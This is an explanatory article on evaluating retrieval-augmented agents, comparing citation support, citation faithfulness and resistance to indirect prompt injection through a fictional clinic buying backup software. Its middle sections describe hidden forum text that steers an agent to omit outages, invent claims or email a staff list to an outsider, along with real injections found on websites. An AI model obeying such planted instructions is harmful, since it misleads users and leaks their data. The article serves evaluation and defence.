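# Evaluating citation faithfulness and prompt-injection security in retrieval-augmented agents

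## How an agent turns retrieved documents into a cited answer

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that fetches documents, reads them, and uses them to answer questions or take actions. Examples include search assistants that reply with linked sources and "deep research" products that spend several minutes reading web pages and return a long report. The citations let a reader check the answer without redoing the search.

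Evaluators of retrieval-augmented agents use citation tests to check whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it, and security tests to check whether hostile text in a fetched page can steer the agent. An answer can pass the citation test and fail the security test, because an attacker may have influenced which true sentences the agent reported. Following one question from the search to the finished answer shows how this can happen.

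### The clinic example

A small clinic asks an agent which of two backup services to buy, Alder or Birch. The clinic, the companies and the documents are fictional. The agent's search turns up four documents:

| Label | Document | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Alder's price page | 6 dollars per user a month |
| D2 | An independent review | Alder restored a test server in two hours and had three outages last year |
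| D3 | Birch's data sheet | 7 dollars per user a month, three hours to restore a server, no outages |
| D4 | A forum page about Alder | Harmless remarks from users |

From these the agent writes:

> Birch looks like the better choice because Alder had three outages last year (D2) and Birch reports none (D3). Birch costs slightly more, at 7 dollars per user a month (D3) compared with Alder's 6 (D1). It also takes three hours to restore a server (D3), while Alder took two in a test (D2).

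In this clean answer, the labels in brackets are citation markers. The recommendation is open to dispute because Birch reported its own spotless record, while an outsider counted Alder's outages. A careful buyer would want an outsider's count for both. The citations are still correct, since each document contains what the answer attributes to it.

### From the question to the context

The model often writes the search query, which is the first step. According to Google's documentation for the tool that connects its Gemini models to web search, the model judges whether a search would improve the answer and, if so, writes one or more queries. For the clinic, these might be "Alder backup price" and "Birch backup outages".

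A search returns far more text than the model needs, so software splits it into pieces and ranks them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used a fairly typical setup for an experiment on Wikipedia ("RAG" is short for retrieval-augmented generation). They split the pages into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and began each chunk with the page's title. For each question, BM25, a keyword-matching formula, selected 30 chunks. A neural ranking model then reordered them, and the top five went to the language model with the question. The other 25 could not affect the answer. If D2 had ranked sixth in the clinic's search, the agent would have had no outages to report, and checking the remaining citations would not have revealed the omission.

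That system searched once per question, whereas research agents search in a loop. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the work and starts several subagents, each running its own searches. The subagents return condensed findings, and the lead agent decides whether to send out more. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such systems run tens to hundreds of retrieval rounds, and that what the agent has already read determines what it looks for next. A page can therefore shape an answer that never cites it. For example, a remark in D4 about a third backup service might lead the agent to research that service, and the report would then cite that company's website instead of D4.

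The selected text goes into the model's context, the single sequence of text from which the model works. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives a short example. It begins with the operator's instructions, which are four rules about when to cite. These are followed by a one-sentence document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, a question asking for the capital of Uganda, and the opening words of the answer, which the model has to continue. A production system's context is much longer, but it also places instructions, documents and question one after another.

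The model then generates its answer one token at a time, predicting each token from everything before it. Some of this output may be a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises and carries out. The search query was already a tool call. Other tools do more than search. Luo and colleagues mention recent products that send emails, fill in forms and write code. The clinic's agent might have a tool for placing the order.

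### Where citation markers come from

In the common designs, a citation such as "(D2)" is either generated text, like the rest of the answer, or the output of a later matching step. A reader may mistake it for a record of where the system got the fact.

For generated citations, van Dort and Heuss studied the single token that determines whether the model cites. After the word "Kampala", the model can produce an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. They measured the model's inclination to cite as the difference between its scores for these two tokens. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values changed this difference. It depended heavily on a shallow match, in which the same name ("Uganda") appeared in both the question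 and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer word had less influence, although one would expect it to have a strong effect if the citation depended on how the model had arrived at its answer.

This evidence comes from one fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and larger models may behave differently. Van Dort and Heuss located the mechanism using one short document at a time. They did not trace how the model reached its answers, so they could not directly compare how it answers with how it cites. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a citation marker shows where a claim came from just because the model wrote the two together.

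Commercial systems make the citation format stricter. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, the software splits documents into sentences (or keeps blocks chosen by the developer), the model writes citations in a standard form as it answers, and the software converts these into a quotation and a location. In a May 2026 edition, Anthropic guaranteed that the citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". This rules out references to documents that do not exist, but it does not guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim or that the model drew on it.

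Google's tool similarly links parts of the answer to web addresses. In Google's sample response, the sentence about Spain winning Euro 2024 links to Al Jazeera. A model trained on data from after the summer of 2024 could have written that sentence from memory, and the link would look the same.

The other design adds citation markers after the answer is written. In Anthropic's research system, once the searching is over, a separate CitationAgent goes through the documents and the report to find places for the citations. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses a simpler version, called generate-then-retrieve, as a baseline. A language model first answers the question. Software then splits the answer and the documents into sentences and adds markers based on the similarity between texts, using BM25 and a small model that compares meanings to search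 for document sentences relevant to the answer.

Wallat and colleagues call citations added in a later pass unfaithful "by design". They say only that citations a model writes along with its answer may reflect how the answer was produced, without any guarantee. "By design" seems slightly too strong, because a later pass can still cite the true source. If the clinic's agent took the outage count from D2 and a later matching step also picks D2, the citation correctly identifies where the count came from. However, the matching step would also have picked D2 if the model had guessed the number correctly.

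In practice the designs overlap. In Wallat and colleagues' experiment, Cohere's Command R+ followed a template in which it first produced an answer without citations and then one with them. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes after-the-fact methods that examine the model's hidden states or attention patterns instead of comparing texts. These methods can more plausibly trace where a statement came from, though van Dort and Heuss note that they often take a lot of computation and need full access to the model. Terminology also varies. A survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), sorts systems by when they fetch the evidence (before, during or after writing) rather than when they write the citation marker.

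### Support and citation faithfulness

Support, also called citation correctness or groundedness, means that the cited source, read alone, backs the claim. Anyone can check it by comparing the answer with the document, without running the model. A source can support a claim even if the source is wrong. For example, D3 supports the statement that Birch reports no outages even if Birch's data sheet is wrong.

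A citation is faithful if the model used the cited source to produce the claim. Because this is a causal relation, two answers with identical text can differ in faithfulness, so reading an answer more carefully can't show whether its citations are faithful.

Wallat and colleagues give a formal definition. Let *A* be the set of documents that the system retrieved, *s* a statement in the answer, and *a* the document that the answer cites for *s*. The citation is faithful if

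1. *a* belongs to *A*,
2. *a* supports *s*, and
3. *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

Under this definition, every faithful citation is also supported. For evaluation, it is more convenient to use "faithfulness" for the third condition alone, because a citation can then have either property without the other, and each failure has its own name.

Suppose Alder's price was in the model's training data. The model writes "6 dollars" from memory and cites D1, which happens to agree. This citation is unused, because D1 supports the claim but played no part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues call this behaviour post-rationalisation and judged it common in the model they tested. Now suppose the agent reads about the three outages in D2, a review, and writes that Alder lost customers' data, citing D2. This citation is unsupported, because the review influenced the claim but doesn't support it.

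An unused citation matters when the source changes, though it may not matter much for a single answer that is true and confirmed by the source. Suppose the clinic checks D1 and finds the right price, 6 dollars, but Alder later raises it to 8 and updates the page. A model that answers from memory will still write 6, even though the clinic uses retrieval so that answers will be based on current documents. The clinic cannot tell from last month's well-supported answers whether this will happen.

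Wallat and colleagues point out that earlier research used "answer faithfulness" for what is really support. Several evaluation products also report a support score as "faithfulness". A high support score means that the documents back most of the claims, but the model may not have used those documents. Comparing two faithfulness scores therefore requires checking what each tool computes.

### Why a document can act as an instruction

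Placing retrieved documents in the model's context lets it cite them, but also exposes it to prompt injection. The operator's rules and a stranger's web page are both natural-language text in the same sequence, and the model processes them with the same computation.

Developers tag each part of the context as system instructions, user message or tool output, and they may wrap documents in delimiters with a warning to treat the contents as data only. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices but not a hard security boundary. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing language models with databases. Attackers used to slip commands into database queries by typing them into web forms. Programmers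 can prevent this completely by sending the form's contents separately from the query, so that the database never interprets them as commands. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

Old telephone networks had a similar problem because they carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that a new system in the 1980s fixed this by sending the commands over a separate channel. Nobody has yet found a comparable separation inside a language model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from the tag around it. Training a model to prioritize the operator's instructions,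 or marking the data more clearly, makes it less likely to obey instructions in a document. David C considers such measures ways to reduce the risk and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate it.

Indirect prompt injection is text in retrieved content that acts as an instruction to the model, against the wishes of the user or operator. It is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the system. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Gupta and Tembey (2026) stress in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the presence of an injected instruction is separate from its success, since the model may ignore it.

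Instruction-like text can also cause trouble when there is no attacker. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) is about the to-do notes, formatting hints and system traces found in ordinary documents. If a moderator on the forum in D4 had asked members to keep their posts to one sentence, an over-obliging agent might shorten its answer to the clinic to one sentence.

A poisoned source is a retrievable document that an attacker wrote or edited to change answers, whether or not it contains instructions. For example, a fake review that invents ten outages at Birch is a poisoned source, even though a search for hidden commands would find nothing in it. The attacker does not need to own a website. Luo and colleagues distinguish attackers who publish their own pages from attackers who edit pages that agents already retrieve often, such as forum threads and encyclopedia entries.

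How much damage an injection can do depends on the agent's tools. David C's rule for an agent that calls tools is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. If the clinic's agent can only write text, an injection does harm through what the clinic reads and then buys. If the agent can also place orders or send email, injected text might cause an unauthorised action, meaning a tool call or data disclosure that the user did not want.

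D4 is the easiest of the clinic's four documents to tamper with, because anyone with a forum account can post there. The clean answer does not cite D4, but D4 was in the context with the operator's instructions while the model wrote every sentence. Malicious text in D4 could therefore change the recommendation to Alder without making any citation false.

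## How injected instructions can produce a correctly cited answer

An injected instruction can leave every citation correct because citation tests and injection tests check different things. A citation test checks whether a document supports a claim, while an injection test checks whether injected text changes the model's behaviour. Injected text can change that behaviour without making any statement false, and false statements can also occur without an attacker, so an agent can pass either test and fail the other.

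### The steered clinic answer

Suppose someone who wants Alder to win the clinic's business has a forum account. In the thread that the agent retrieves as D4, this person posts a friendly comment containing a hidden line, which human readers can't see, asking AI assistants to recommend Alder and leave out its outages. The clinic asks its question again, the search returns the same four documents, and the agent writes:

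> Alder looks like the better choice. It costs 6 dollars per user a month (D1) and restored a test server in two hours (D2).

The clinic can find the price in D1 and the two-hour restore time in D2, so both citations are correct. They may also be faithful, if the model took each fact from the document it cited. D4 supplied neither fact, so the agent had no reason to cite it. The hidden line affected which facts the agent chose and what it concluded from them.

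This is a steered answer, meaning that an injected instruction determined its selection, emphasis or verdict. The verdict isn't necessarily wrong. Alder is cheaper and restored a server faster, so a buyer who cares most about those things could reasonably prefer it.

An agent could have written the same two sentences without any injected instruction. If the search software had split D2 into pieces and passed on the restore test but not the outages, the model would have received text describing a cheaper, faster service, with little reason to avoid it. A check that uses only the answer and its cited documents must score both cases the same, because its input is identical. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to find out what the agent would have written without the hidden line, usually by running it again with that line removed.

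A strict checker could flag "Alder looks like the better choice" as unsupported, since none of the four documents makes that claim. It would then also have to flag the clean answer's preference for Birch, which no document states either. Recommendations are the agent's own judgement about the evidence, so flagging all of them would not separate the steered ones from the rest.

A more promising idea is to check for completeness as well as support. An evaluator could check whether the answer omits anything important from the documents it cites, and leaving out the three outages in D2 would then count against the steered answer. This would catch the clinic's case, but the honest answer with the missing piece would fail in the same way, so failing wouldn't show that anyone had interfered. The check also wouldn't help if the steering affected which documents the agent cited. An answer that compared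 only the prices in D1 and D3 would represent both prices fairly and never mention D2.

Steering can even improve a support score. The steered answer has two citations, compared with six in the clean answer, so the model has fewer chances to misquote a source.

Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, describe a similar problem for agents that help scientists. An instruction planted in a paper could bias a literature summary toward the attacker's preferred account, and one planted in a dataset's documentation could lead the agent to drop inconvenient rows from an analysis. They argue that readers of the finished paper couldn't detect either change without inspecting a detailed log of the agent's work, and that most current systems don't keep a good enough log. The article is a perspective piece and doesn't test this experimentally, but the dropped rows closely resemble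 the dropped outages.

Longer answers make the problem harder to notice. Luo and colleagues point out that a corrupted sub-conclusion in a research report may sit among dozens of correct citations. A reader who checks ten of those citations and finds them accurate will probably trust the report more, including the part an attacker influenced.

### Support and steering can vary separately

The clinic's agent can produce all four combinations of support and steering:

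| | No injected instruction shaped the answer | An injected instruction shaped the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The sources back every citation | The agent recommends Birch and reports both companies' outage records correctly. | The agent recommends Alder, cites its price and restore time correctly, and omits its outages. |
| A source does not back its citation | The agent misreads D2 and writes that Alder lost customers' data, citing D2. | Hidden text in D4 asks assistants to say that Birch lost customers' data. The agent says so and cites D3. |

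Citation faithfulness and resistance to injection can occur in any combination, so neither implies the other, though they may still be correlated in practice. An attacker who wants the agent to state a falsehood will often need a claim that no honest document supports, which a support check has a good chance of flagging. An attacker who only needs the agent to make a favourable choice among true facts doesn't face this risk. How much a support score reveals about injection therefore depends on attackers' goals, which the score doesn't measure.

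In the bottom row, a support check should flag both claims about lost data. The evaluator would see two similar errors, although one came from a misreading and the other from an attack. The developer might fix the misreading by improving the model or the way the software presents documents, but to fix the attack, someone has to find the forum post and work out why the agent obeyed it. If the evaluator labels both errors "hallucination", the usual word for a model's invented statements, nobody will look for the post.

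Security tests have the opposite limitation. An agent might ignore every injected instruction in the tests and still misread D2. Its perfect security score would be accurate, but it would still give the clinic a false claim about Alder.

Luo and colleagues separate these concerns in their list of security goals for research agents. They want credible evidence to support a report's factual conclusions, and they want product rankings to be free from manipulation by page owners. They treat fair ranking as a special case of sound conclusions but list it separately because of the commercial incentives. The clinic's case suggests another reason to list it separately, since a manipulated ranking can rest entirely on facts that credible evidence supports.

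### Six ways a cited answer can fail

Models produce unsupported and unused citations even without an attacker. An invented reference is an extreme case of an unsupported citation, because the source does not exist.

The steered answer by definition depends on an injected instruction, but that instruction need not reverse the verdict. Hidden text in D4 might lead the agent to keep Birch as its choice but mention Birch's clean record only in the last sentence, or to drop Birch from a list of services worth a trial. Some of these changes would be too slight for a reader to notice, even when comparing the steered answer with the clean one.

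An agent can also cite a poisoned source accurately. If it reads the fake review of ten invented outages at Birch, repeats the figure and cites the review, the citation is both supported and faithful. Checking the claim against its source cannot reveal that the review is false.

A laundered citation credits an attacker's claim to a trusted source that does not contain it. If the agent takes the ten outages from the fake review but cites D2, the independent review of Alder, the clinic will think that a reputable outsider counted them. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, gives a definition with four conditions:

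1. The answer contains the false claim that the attacker chose.
2. The answer cites the trusted source.
3. The trusted source does not support the claim.
4. The attacker's document influenced the answer more than any other document did.

Guo assumes an attacker who controls a single document and cannot remove the others, so the model still receives the correct evidence. The trusted source is also relevant to the question, since a citation to an obviously unrelated page would look suspicious. Laundering is possible because separate processes produce the citation marker and determine the claim. Guo's attack met the first three conditions in up to 84% of answers from the most susceptible of six models. This figure does not account for the fourth condition.

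The third condition means that an accurate support check should reject a laundered citation. The check would show that D2 does not mention ten outages at Birch, but not that the figure came from a fake review, because it never examines that review. This limitation is central to Guo's case for testing which source caused the answer. The rejection is still useful to a clinic that only wants to avoid acting on a false claim.

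In the remaining failure, the agent takes an unauthorised action but still gives a sound answer. Suppose the clinic's agent can send email, and hidden text in D4 causes it to send the staff list to an outside address before it writes the clean answer recommending Birch. A reader who checks all six citations will find nothing wrong, because the damage happened in a tool call that the answer doesn't mention.

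Steered answers, poisoned sources, laundered citations and unauthorised actions all need an attacker as defined here, but honest mistakes can look much the same. An agent may write a one-sided summary without being steered, credit a claim to the wrong document, or send an email that nobody wanted. A careless reviewer may attribute another company's outages to Birch. Luo and colleagues include failures without an attacker in their threat scale, at the lowest level, on the grounds that they cause the same harm as attacks and share defences with them. The distinction may hardly matter for the clinic's purchase, but it matters for estimating future risk, because an attacker can repeat a successful trick and aim it at particular questions, whereas a model's ordinary errors do not follow anyone's interests.

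### MITRE's entry on citation manipulation

Security teams already have a standard name for some of these failures. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry AML.T0067.000, "Citations", covers attackers who manipulate an AI system's citations to make a response look trustworthy. The July 2026 release lists three variants: giving the wrong citation, making up a new one, and giving the right citation for data supplied by the attacker. Guo attributes a fourth variant, "authority bias", to MITRE, but the July text does not contain it.

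The wrong-citation variant includes laundering, the variant with attacker-provided data matches the accurately cited poisoned source, and the invented-citation variant is a kind of unsupported citation. The steered clinic answer fits none of these three variants because nobody manipulated its citations. The attacker changed the selection and the verdict. The agent then cited the remaining facts correctly, which made the answer look trustworthy.

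AML.T0067, the broader entry to which "Citations" belongs, is the closest match for the steered answer. It covers prompts that manipulate parts of a response, including links, document metadata and suggested next steps, so that users will trust it. It also covers attempts to get the user to take certain actions, which would include buying Alder. But the entry is mainly about making a response appear trustworthy, whereas the person who posted in D4 wanted to change the recommendation and got the trustworthy appearance without further effort.

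| Failure | Result of an accurate support check | Closest ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citation | Fail | "Citations" (wrong or invented citation), if an attacker caused it |
| Unused citation | Pass | None, since there is no attack |
| Steered answer | Can pass | AML.T0067, manipulation of trusted output components |
| Poisoned source cited accurately | Pass | "Citations" (right citation, attacker's data) |
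| Laundered citation | Fail | "Citations" (wrong citation) |
| Unauthorised action beside a sound answer | Pass | AML.T0086, exfiltration through an agent's tools, if data leaves |

The match is loose partly because ATLAS classifies what attackers do, while the six failures describe what happens to the user. One attack can therefore fall under several ATLAS entries. Posting the hidden line in D4 could also count as "RAG Poisoning" (AML.T0070), which covers malicious content placed where a retrieval system will index it. That content can be false information or injected instructions, so the fake review of Birch would also count, although the two documents need different detection methods.

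MITRE also rates the maturity of each technique, with citation manipulation rated "Demonstrated" and data theft through an agent's tools rated "Realized". This suggests it has stronger evidence of real attacks through tools. Citation manipulation may be rated lower partly because it is hard to notice. A stolen file can turn up elsewhere or leave a record in a log, but a buyer who chose Alder on skewed advice may never learn that the advice was manipulated.

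### Injected instructions on the public web

People plant instructions for AI systems on public websites, although most that researchers have found are crude. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive of mostly static web pages with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. Google's researchers looked for phrases typical of injections, used a Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match and whether the text was out of place on its page, and then reviewed the results by hand.

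The phrase search alone produced mostly false alarms, because research papers, blog posts and security articles quote injections to explain them. An article by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, is hard to classify because it opens with a harmless instruction of its own, which tells AI agents to treat the article's examples as educational and not to follow them.

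Some of the genuine injections Google found were attempts to make AI assistants promote a website's business over others, as the hidden line in D4 does for Alder. One elaborate version seemed to come from an automated tool for search engine optimisation, which means getting websites to rank higher in search results. If vendors are adding such text to their customers' pages as a routine service, these attempts could spread without anyone involved thinking of themselves as an attacker.

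Other site owners asked for a playful tone or tried to keep AI agents away. Some wanted summaries of their pages to include extra context for readers. Google considers these requests for context benign but notes that similar instructions could add misinformation or send users to another site.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the number of pages, so this could be a large rise or a few additions to a small base. It's also unclear whether the figure includes attempts to steer answers. Google's list of findings applies the word "malicious" only to attempts to steal data or destroy files, and it lists promotion separately. If the 32% uses the same labels, it excludes promotional injections, which most resemble the clinic's case.

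The search probably also missed some injections, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login, and a phrase search cannot find unusual wording. The injections Google did find were mostly unsophisticated. The attempts at theft and destruction looked largely like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, with few signs of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

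Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* examines ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. About half, going by the aims Sewani assigns to them, were meant to trigger an action or disclosure, such as a $5,000 payment, the deletion of files or the release of a secret key. The others were meant to change what an assistant told its user or to stop it from answering.

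One of the ten hid a paragraph in a website's footer, with instructions for any AI system summarising the page to credit a named person and suggest contacting him for consulting or licensing. Sewani calls this "attribution hijacking". But if that person did write the page, the credit would be accurate and would pass a support check. The harm would then be the unrequested advertisement, making this a small real-world attempt to steer an answer with correct attribution. The writer also asked for an irrelevant word again and again, perhaps to test whether the trick worked.

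Another injection falsely claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. Sewani suggests that silencing an assistant this way could be useful against systems that moderate or review content. Suppression can also distort an answer that draws on several documents. If D2 carried such a notice and the clinic's agent obeyed it by ignoring the review, the answer would omit Alder's outages, but its citations to D1 and D3 would still be correct. The reviewer might have added the notice only to keep AI systems off the site, without meaning to help Alder.

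Sewani reads the ten cases as proof that attackers are actively using injection as a weapon, and thinks the reuse of similar text across several sites suggests organised tools. Some of the evidence fits a milder explanation. The text asking for the secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual term for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, and the false copyright notice asks for a poem about corn. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered the Google and Forcepoint reports the week they appeared, concluded that neither team had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

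According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, Unit 42 described in March 2026 what it believed to be the first observed use of indirect injection to try to get an advert past an AI reviewer. The case is only partly comparable to the clinic's, since an advert reviewer may give a verdict without citing any documents. But in both cases, someone with a commercial interest wants a favourable judgement from a system that is supposed to be impartial.

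Finding an injection on a page does not show that any agent followed it. Google searched stored pages, and Sewani analysed the text of the ten injections without reporting how any assistant responded. A later Forcepoint laboratory experiment, described by Gibney in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, measured compliance directly. Gibney set the criteria for success in advance, then gave emails containing a hidden instruction to one email summariser with no safeguards. The injection worked every time. A commercial research agent with several layers of defence may resist injections much better, but crawling the web cannot show by how much.

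## Checking whether the cited source supports the claim

A support checker measures how much of an answer its cited documents support. Most checkers open each link, split the answer into claims, pair each claim with its cited passages, judge whether those passages support the claim, and combine the judgements into a score. Tools differ at every step, so the same answer can get quite different scores.

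### Opening the links

The first step checks only whether the cited page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested the web addresses that ten models and agents had cited in answers to 100 research questions. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page must once have existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

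Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the addresses each model cited failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% had no archived copy. A deep research agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate on both measures and cited the most addresses, 113 per question. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of the addresses failed, but most of those had worked at some point. For four of OpenAI's search models, every failed address lacked an archived copy, which suggests that these models sometimes wrote addresses without taking them from search results.

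Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but they could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never visited counts as hallucinated. The sample size is also unclear, because the abstract gives 53,090 addresses for this part of the study, while the counts listed for the ten models add up to 23,269. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

Dead links are relatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing addresses and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of failed addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. The tool's results were inconclusive for 10 to 20% of addresses, usually because a site blocked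 automated visitors or charged for access.

A working link may lead to a page that has changed since the agent read it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of three open-source deep research systems, avoided this problem by checking claims against the page text saved in each system's log. Evaluators can also use the log to find cited addresses that the agent never fetched, even if the pages exist.

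### From sentences to judgements

The simplest way to split an answer is by sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) does this for ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark for scoring citations automatically. But a sentence often makes several claims. "It costs 6 dollars per user a month (D1) and restored a test server in two hours (D2)" makes two, and if one were wrong, a sentence-level check would fail both. Splitting further gives partial credit, but "it costs 6 dollars" can't be checked on its own unless the splitter replaces "it" with "Alder".

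*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) uses a two-stage procedure for human raters, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), to handle unclear wording. Raters first see the output without its source and say whether they can interpret it. Those who can then see the source and judge whether it supports all of the information in the output. Hiding the source at first made raters stricter about ambiguity, because they could not use it to guess what the model meant.

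Matching citations to claims is easy in the clinic's answer because each label directly follows its fact. In a long report, one marker may cover a whole paragraph, or a sentence may rely on a citation two sections earlier. Hirsch and colleagues had a language model decide which citations belonged to which sentence. Longer sources also take longer to check. ALCE uses 100-word passages, which a person can check quickly, whereas commercial products tend to cite entire web pages.

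The judging step usually checks for entailment, which means that one text makes another true. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes a premise (the cited passage) and a hypothesis (the claim) and predicts whether the first entails the second. ALCE uses an NLI model called TRUE. Many newer checkers use a general language model instead.

The instructions given to that model can lower the standard considerably. AIS raters accept an output only if the source supports every part of it. Hirsch and colleagues' prompt, adapted from an earlier tool called LongCite, counts a statement as "fully supported" if the documents back "most information in the statement". A sentence with five correct details and an invented date would fail under AIS but could be rated fully supported under this prompt.

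### The ALCE and RAGAS formulas

ALCE reports two citation scores. Let *s* be a statement in the answer and *C* the set of passages it cites. Let φ(premise, hypothesis) equal 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise.

**Citation recall** is 1 for a statement *s* if *C* contains at least one passage and φ(all passages in *C* joined, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise. An uncited statement therefore scores 0 even if it is true. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.

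**Citation precision** applies to each citation and penalises irrelevant ones. A cited passage *c* is irrelevant if both of these hold:

1. φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the passage does not support the statement alone.
2. φ(the other passages in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1, so the statement does not need it.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations. An answer can therefore cite two price lists for the same price without a penalty if each list supports that price.

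ALCE joins the passages cited in a sentence, so it cannot detect when two labels in that sentence are swapped. If the clinic's agent attached D2 to Alder's price and D1 to the restore time, the joined text and both scores would stay the same. Catching this mistake requires checking each claim against its own citation.

RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, computes a simpler score. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, have a language model break the answer into short statements and then judge each one against the retrieved text. Their score is

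*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|,

where |*S*| is the number of statements and |*V*| is the number that the retrieved text supports. They call this ratio faithfulness, though it measures support. The tool's documentation page, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, gives the same formula.

RAGAS checks statements against everything the system retrieved, including documents that the answer never cites. Suppose the fake review of ten outages at Birch is among the retrieved documents, and the agent repeats the figure but cites D2. ALCE should reject this citation, because D2 contains nothing about Birch. RAGAS would count the statement as supported, because the fake review contains it. The RAGAS score therefore does not measure whether citations are correct.

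Some tools use the name "faithfulness" for an even weaker test. The DeepEval toolkit counts a claim as faithful if the retrieved text doesn't contradict it. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval to compare several search methods, whose faithfulness scores all fell between 0.893 and 0.902. A version with no retrieved text scored 0.978, since there was nothing for its claims to contradict.

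### Scoring the clinic's answers

The steered answer recommended Alder in one sentence, then gave Alder's price and restore time in another, citing D1 and D2. The clean answer recommended Birch and gave six facts with six citations over three sentences. The table is based on a hypothetical strict judge who accepts every factual claim but rejects both recommendations, because no document states that either service is better.

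| Score | Steered answer (Alder) | Clean answer (Birch) |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE citation recall | 1 of 2 sentences, 0.50 | 2 of 3 sentences, 0.67 |
| ALCE citation precision | 2 of 2 citations, 1.00 | 4 of 6 citations, 0.67 |
| Recall, exempting sentences that need no citation | 1 of 1 sentence, 1.00 | 2 of 3 sentences, 0.67 |
| RAGAS ratio | 2 of 3 statements, 0.67 | 6 of 7 statements, 0.86 |

Both facts in the steered answer pass under every rule. Only the verdict, "Alder looks like the better choice", can lower its score, and many evaluators leave it out. Gao and colleagues score every sentence, arguing that nearly all model-written sentences contain information worth citing. Hirsch and colleagues follow a later practice of first asking a language model whether each sentence needs a citation. Their prompt exempts introductions, transitions, summaries, conclusions and inferences from earlier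 information. The verdict would probably qualify as an introduction or a conclusion, so the evaluator would drop it and give the steered answer full marks.

With this exemption, the steered answer scores higher than the clean one because of how the agent arranged its sentences. The clean answer puts its verdict in the same sentence as two facts about outages, so the sentence isn't exempt and the strict judge fails it. The steered answer keeps its verdict in a separate sentence, which the evaluator ignores. If the evaluator split sentences into claims before applying the exemption, both answers would score 1.00.

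Evaluators disagree on how to treat conclusions. Under another prompt in Hirsch and colleagues' system, which matches citations to sentences, a report's conclusions require evidence but "subjective claims" do not. A recommendation of one backup service over another could count as either a conclusion or a subjective claim.

Scoring the verdict lowers the steered answer's recall to 0.50, but it also lowers the score of the honest recommendation of Birch. The RAGAS ratio also depends partly on the answer's length. Each answer contains one unsupported verdict, which lowers the short answer's score by a third and the long one's by a seventh. The agent could raise the steered answer's score by adding more true facts about Alder's price.

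The RAGAS score of the steered answer might also rise because of the attacker's own text. D4 is part of the retrieved text, so if the forum post says that Alder is the better service, a lenient judge could count the verdict as supported. This could happen even if the judge treats the post purely as evidence. (Text that gives instructions to the judge is a further risk, which a later section covers.)

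A verdict is easier to check when the question states how to decide. If the clinic had asked which service reported fewer outages last year, D2 and D3 together would entail the answer "Birch", and an ordinary entailment test would reject "Alder". But the clinic asked only which service to buy, without saying how much an outage matters compared with a dollar. An evaluator could add their own criteria, but would then be testing the agent against preferences the clinic never expressed.

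### Why omissions need a reference list

Support checks examine only the sentences in the answer, so they can't detect missing facts. To score omissions, the evaluator needs a list of facts that a good answer should include.

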